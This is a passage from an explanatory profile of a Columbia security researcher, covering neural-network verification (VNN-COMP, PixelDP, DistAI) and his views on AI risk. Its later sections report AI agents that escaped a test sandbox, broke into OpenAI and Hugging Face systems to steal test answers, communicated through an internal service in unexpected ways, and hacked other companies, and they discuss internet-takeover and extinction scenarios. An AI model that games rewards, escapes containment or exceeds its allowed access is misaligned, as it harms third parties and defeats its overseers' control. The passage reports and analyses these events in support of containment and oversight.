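The competition has grown. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams, and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists 13 tools and 3,373 problems in the main track. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, and a wrong answer loses 150.

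α,β-CROWN won again in 2026, with 2,344.0 points out of a possible 2,400 after the organisers weighted the 24 benchmarks equally. It solved 94% of the problems, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. This time the whole team came from UIUC, led by Huan Zhang and a student, Xiangru Zhong. The 2026 win is evidence for the lasting value of methods that Jana helped to develop, but his group did not enter the tool.

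Vibecheck came a close second with 2,278.6 points. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Bak had already written another verifier, nnenum, and Vibecheck uses published techniques, including the adjustment of α. Even so, the result suggests that a team with the right expertise can now build a competitive verifier without years of programming.

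The benchmarks include ACAS Xu, image and malware classifiers, a sentence classifier, power-grid models and controllers for machines. The largest network is VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), from a 2022 benchmark. α,β-CROWN must have solved some of the 18 VGG-16 problems, because a zero on any benchmark would have limited its total to 2,300. The total does not show whether the tool proved any properties of VGG-16 or only found counterexamples.

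The number of parameters alone is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. One of the benchmarks has networks with up to 67 million parameters but only two inputs. The benchmark for vision transformers, which share their basic design with language models, has 3,072 inputs but no more than 76,000 parameters. Large language models have billions of parameters. Even if verifiers could handle that size, someone would have to express the desired behaviour as a formula, and it is hard to see how to do that for "gives no dangerous advice".

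The properties that verifiers prove are often very narrow. A benchmark of deliberately hard image problems allows each pixel to change by between 1/255 and 8/255 of its full range, depending on the network. A proof for one of these images would not cover a rotated copy or a new photograph of the same object. The benchmark's 60 problems include 18 that α,β-CROWN had failed to solve in 1,000 seconds.

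Rounding also remains a problem, because many verifiers treat a network's calculations as exact, while real networks run on rounded numbers. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that missed the stated conditions by a small margin, so a proof and a counterexample for the same problem could in principle both count as correct. In 2026 the organisers required a counterexample's input to meet its conditions exactly. If the output met its conditions only to within 0.0001, the tool kept its points, but the organisers did not count the result against a tool that had claimed a proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that borderline cases can still depend on the software that runs the network.

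The organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance, so they may score a false proof as correct unless another tool finds a valid counterexample. Their long-term goal is to require proofs that a separate program can check.

### PixelDP

Jana also worked on a guarantee that depends much less on a network's internal details. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues, 2018) presented PixelDP, which adds random noise inside the network and averages its predictions over many runs. The idea comes from differential privacy, which adds noise to a calculation to limit how much changing one person's record can affect the results. PixelDP treats an image's pixels like those records. In the simplest case, it guarantees that no change up to a chosen size alters the answer if the winning label's average score is more than e^(2s)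 times that of every other label, where s measures how much such a change can shift the noisy output. With s = 0.5 the factor is about 2.7, so scores of 0.7 and 0.2 pass and scores of 0.6 and 0.3 do not. The guarantee applies to the averaged, noisy classifier instead of the original network, and it holds only with a chosen level of confidence because PixelDP estimates the averages from a limited number of runs. Accepting these limits let Lecuyer and colleagues apply PixelDP to Google's Inception network for ImageNet photographs, which was far larger than the networks in the ReluVal experiments.

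### DistAI and proofs about ordinary software

Jana's OSDI prize was for *DistAI* (Yao, Tao and colleagues, 2021), according to Columbia University's *Software Systems Laboratory Wins Best Paper Awards*. The paper presents a system that helps to prove properties of distributed protocols, the rules by which several computers coordinate.

One of their examples is the Ricart-Agrawala protocol, which lets computers take turns using a shared resource. A computer asks all the others for permission and may use the resource once they have all replied. The property to prove is that two computers never use the resource at the same time.

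The natural proof is by induction: show that the property holds at the start and that no step can break it. Here that fails. Imagine that A is using the resource while B already has everyone's permission, including A's. The property holds at that moment, but B's next step breaks it. The real protocol never reaches this state, and the proof needs additional facts that rule it out. Two are enough:

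- No two computers have both given each other permission.
- A computer using the resource has permission from all the others.

If A is using the resource, B must have given A permission, so A cannot have given B permission and B has to wait. Together with the original property, these facts form an inductive invariant, a statement that is true at the start and that every step preserves. Finding one by hand can take a long time.

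DistAI simulates the protocol with different numbers of computers and records the states that occur. It then lists short formulas that hold in all the recorded states, giving priority to the strongest, and passes them to IVy, an existing tool that uses an SMT solver to check whether they form an inductive invariant. When a formula fails, DistAI weakens it and tries again. For example, it might start with "every computer has permission from every other" and weaken this to "every computer has permission from every other or is not using the resource", which is the second fact above. A misleading simulation can waste time but cannot produce a false proof, because IVy checks every step.

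DistAI verified 13 of 14 protocols, each in under a minute. That was almost 50% more than either of two earlier systems, I4 and FOL-IC3, could verify. Yao and colleagues also proved that DistAI will eventually find a suitable invariant if one exists in the form it searches. That form covers statements about all computers but not statements that some computer with a given property exists. A successor, *DuoAI* (2022), handles both kinds of statement and verified more than two dozen protocols, including versions of Paxos, a widely used method for getting computers to agree. Both systems prove that a protocol's design is sound but do not check whether a program implements it correctly.

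According to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), the company's AI model Claude has since proved security properties of the compiled code in 123 open-source libraries, in a collaboration with the verification company Theorem. Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) reports that the libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, Google's project for fuzzing open-source software.

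DistAI searches a restricted set of short formulas and is guaranteed to succeed eventually. A language model is not, but it can attempt proofs about much more complicated code. Both approaches check the proof separately, so trusting the result doesn't require trusting the system that found the proof.

Claude's proofs also have limits. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), they cover 239 entry points that fuzzers already used, inputs smaller than 64 MB, and a model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. Within those limits, the program exits without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check on every input. Some libraries in the frankencerts study accepted forged certificates, and a certificate library could do the same while satisfying all these conditions.

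## AI agents and Jana's public views on AI risk

Jana's early public statements at Columbia were about privacy. In 2016, he told Columbia Computer Science that users should decide what data an app can see. He said that useful features need a lot of data, which can also serve other purposes. For example, a burglar might use the same data that a thermostat uses to detect that nobody is home.

Darkly, Jana's filter for camera apps, gave users some of this control, but he didn't think technology alone would be enough. Manufacturers collected as much data as they could and had little incentive to protect it, so they were unlikely to fix privacy problems without public pressure. Jana planned to help propose and enact regulations and legislation. He saw an opportunity because perceptual computing was still new enough for designers to build in security from the start.

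After Jana began working on neural networks, he also became concerned about rare failures. The Columbia Data Science Institute says such failures could be dangerous in self-driving cars, automated passenger screening and medical diagnosis. It cites a fatal crash in which a Tesla failed to detect a white truck against a bright sky. DeepXplore's darkened road images test for such failures, which can happen without any attacker.

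### From neural networks to AI agents

Jana now describes his research as also including AI agents. He identifies an obstacle in the mismatch between programs, which are discrete, and the mathematics of modern machine learning, which is continuous. He has worked on this problem in two directions. DeepXplore and α,β-CROWN apply program testing and proof to neural networks, and NEUZZ applies gradients to programs. He writes that both directions depend on finding descriptions of a system that are "small enough to reason about and precise enough to verify".

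Agents seem to be the least developed part of this research program. The tools Jana highlights on his homepage work on neural networks or on programs, and none verifies an agent, which combines the two.

Some of his recent research examines abilities that a coding agent needs. In *Sense and Sensitivity* (2025), he and his co-authors distinguished two ways a language model can remember code from a long input. Lexical recall means repeating the code word for word, and semantic recall means understanding what it does. Suppose a long file contains a function that doubles a number and subtracts 3. A researcher could test lexical recall by asking the model to copy out the function, and semantic recall by asking what the function returns for 10, which is 17.

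Leading models had almost perfect lexical recall wherever the code appeared in the input. Their semantic recall accuracy dropped by a median of 92.73% when the code was in the middle. This is probably a relative drop, so an accuracy of 80% would fall to about 6%. A model that quotes a security check correctly may therefore still be wrong about what the check does.

The team also measured how much existing tests depend on semantic recall and found that CRUXEval, a widely used test of reasoning about code, depends on it much less than the team's own test, SemTrace. Models can do well on CRUXEval partly by matching familiar patterns, so a good score can hide the problem. The study did not cover writing or debugging code, and it did not settle whether the problem keeps growing at extreme lengths. Its figures are for the models available at the time, and later models may do better.

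Jana has also co-written research on security weaknesses in AI coding assistants.

His spring 2026 course on machine-learning security began with the question of how the subject differs from traditional security. According to Columbia University's *COMS 4995* (2026), the course covers attacks including:

- prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model will read
- data poisoning, which corrupts the examples used in training
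- model stealing, which copies a model by studying its answers.

The defences include policy enforcement, which restricts what a system may do, and defence in depth, which layers protections in case one fails. The assigned reading combines an early paper on adversarial examples with parts of OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report. A project counts for half the grade, and a quiz, a paper presentation and discussion make up the rest.

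### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, several layers of protection failed at OpenAI during tests of how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. OpenAI ran the models as agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep them off the internet, and turned off some safeguards so that the tests would show their full abilities. The agents got out of the sandbox and broke into the research systems of OpenAI and the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI attributes most of the activity to an unreleased research model, with GPT-5.6 Sol also involved.

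Willison (2026) writes in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* that the agents broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test. He describes ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing which model was responsible, and OpenAI acknowledged five days later that the agents were its own. OpenAI calls their actions an unintended by-product of trying to solve the tests.

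Other companies had similar incidents. In *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, Futrelle (2026) reports that Anthropic's agents had hacked four other companies and Meta's had hacked one. He concludes that people should be afraid and that governments should regulate aggressively.

### The September 2026 interview

By September, the public argument had moved on to human extinction. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) identifies his resignation as the main trigger for the latest round of warnings. *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some AI researchers supported Coxon's warning while the Pentagon rejected it.

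In Columbia Engineering's *Columbia Experts Urge Calm Amid AI Panic* (2026), an interview published on 14 September, Jana called the recent extinction claims "highly speculative". He thought it more plausible that AI would make human conflict much worse by intensifying cyberattacks or malicious biological research, but said that it "won't independently just decide to kill everyone". Franzen is also more worried about people using AI to hurt other people.

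The part about cyberattacks has some support. In August, people who signed a separate letter on cyber defence predicted that attacks using AI would become more frequent and more complicated in the following months, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). They also urged leading AI companies to provide AI access, money and training to defenders of critical infrastructure.

Vishal Misra, Columbia Engineering's vice dean of AI, took part in the same interview. Misra saw the Hugging Face hack as a sign only of lax security. He said that agents "don't have a volition of their own" and pursue only what people trained them to pursue. According to Columbia Engineering, both men believe that people should stay calm, that AI's defensive abilities need strengthening, and that the field should become more open and transparent.

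### Was it only lax security?

Much of OpenAI's own account supports Misra. The sandbox was supposed to isolate the agents but did not. There had also been warnings in May, when agents used an internal service in unexpected ways to communicate with one another, and in early July, when they compromised that service and caused an outage. OpenAI acknowledged that it could have reacted sooner to prevent the hack, according to the Inquirer. It also says that the safeguards on its public products would have detected the agents' activity as unsafe.

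In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI blames misalignment in training and evaluation as well as security. Misalignment is a mismatch between what a model does and what its developers intend. One cause is reward hacking, which is getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend, such as by stealing the answers to a test. OpenAI also mentions difficult tasks that gave the agents no safe way to stop, and says that persistence, though useful, can make misalignment worse.

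Misra's remark about training is compatible with this explanation. If training rewards solving a task by any means, an agent may, without any volition, do what was rewarded in a way its developers never wanted. Misra seems to accept at least part of this, because Columbia University's *Talks & Media* summarizes his comments to the Associated Press later that month as blaming both reward design and lax sandbox security. "Lax security, nothing more" is therefore too simple. Better security could have stopped the agents, but lax security does not explain why they tried to break into another company's systems.

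### The October 2026 letter

In October, 420 scientists wrote in *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* (2026) that the recent incidents could be evidence of the need for better alignment or of an irresponsible lapse in standard security practice, and that both better alignment and stronger sandboxes were necessary. The scientists included Yoshua Bengio, an AI researcher at the Université de Montréal, and Dan Boneh, a cryptographer at Stanford. Their warning that future incidents would be "far more damaging" without immediate changes made headlines, including The Canadian Press' *More damaging AI hacking incidents to come, scientists warn* (2026).

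The signatories made three recommendations. Organizations that develop, deploy or test models capable of cyberattacks should immediately adopt strong containment, and at first should keep them offline by default. An international body should set standards for alignment and for forms of containment that allow more outside access. Organizations should have to report to this body any security incidents involving containment failures, and the reports should eventually become public.

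Disconnecting a model from the internet is the simplest of these measures but also the most restrictive, because many useful tasks need access. The signatories want the range of actions a connected model may take to depend on how well people can predict its behavior, an ability they call "currently limited".

Jana's methods suit containment better than alignment. "No data leaves this sandbox except through this channel" is a property of ordinary software, and a team could in principle state it exactly and try to prove it. Nobody has such a formula for alignment. But OpenAI's agents escaped through a previously unknown flaw in a service the sandbox relied on, and a proof about the sandbox that assumed the service worked correctly would have missed it.

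The letter has something in common with Jana's views. Mandatory reporting would put outside pressure on companies, which he thought in 2016 was necessary for privacy. Both the letter and his September remarks treat cyberattacks as a serious danger. But Jana spoke of AI worsening conflict between people, while the letter is about harm that nobody ordered. The Hugging Face hack had no human attacker, so it is an example of the harm described in the letter rather than the danger Jana considered more plausible.

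### The disagreement over extinction

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, is much more worried than Jana. Franzen reports that Hubinger personally estimates a greater than 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction within the next decade. Bengio has also taken the possibility seriously for years. He signed the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. He also supported the October letter, so worrying about extinction is compatible with wanting ordinary security improvements.

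The incident gives Hubinger's side some support. The agents did serious harm without instructions to, got around the controls meant to contain them, and communicated in ways their developer had not expected. OpenAI had seen some of this behaviour weeks earlier and still failed to prevent the hack. These are reasons to doubt that a company can reliably control more capable agents, especially if it relies on a single barrier.

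It also weakens one possible reading of Jana's reassurance that AI would not independently "decide" to kill everyone. The agents harmed Hugging Face while trying to do well on a test, and they did not need to decide to harm it. An AI system could in principle cause a much larger disaster the same way, as a side effect of pursuing some other goal, and Jana did not address that possibility in his published remark.

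Even so, the incident is weak evidence that AI will cause human extinction. The agents attacked computer systems to get test answers, and nothing in OpenAI's account shows them trying to hurt people or gain lasting control. To cause extinction, an AI system would need far greater abilities and a way to do physical harm on a huge scale, and people would have to fail repeatedly to stop it. The incident doesn't show how likely any of these steps is, so it cannot confirm Hubinger's 10% or show that the true figure is close to zero. Jana's word "speculative" is fair in that sense, though the risk may still deserve precautions.

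Some serious AI risks fall short of extinction. Days after Hubinger's estimate, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that AI could take over the entire internet in 6 to 12 months, as Franzen reports. Amodei called for laboratories and countries to cooperate in pacing AI development, with more outside observers. Several executives had by then endorsed slowing development for safety reasons, which intensified the debate over how plausible the worst scenarios are, according to the Associated Press' *A Look at AI Doomsday Scenarios* (2026). A takeover of the internet would be a disaster in Jana's own field, computer security, even if nobody died. The public record of containment failures that the October signatories want would help show whether such a takeover is becoming more likely.
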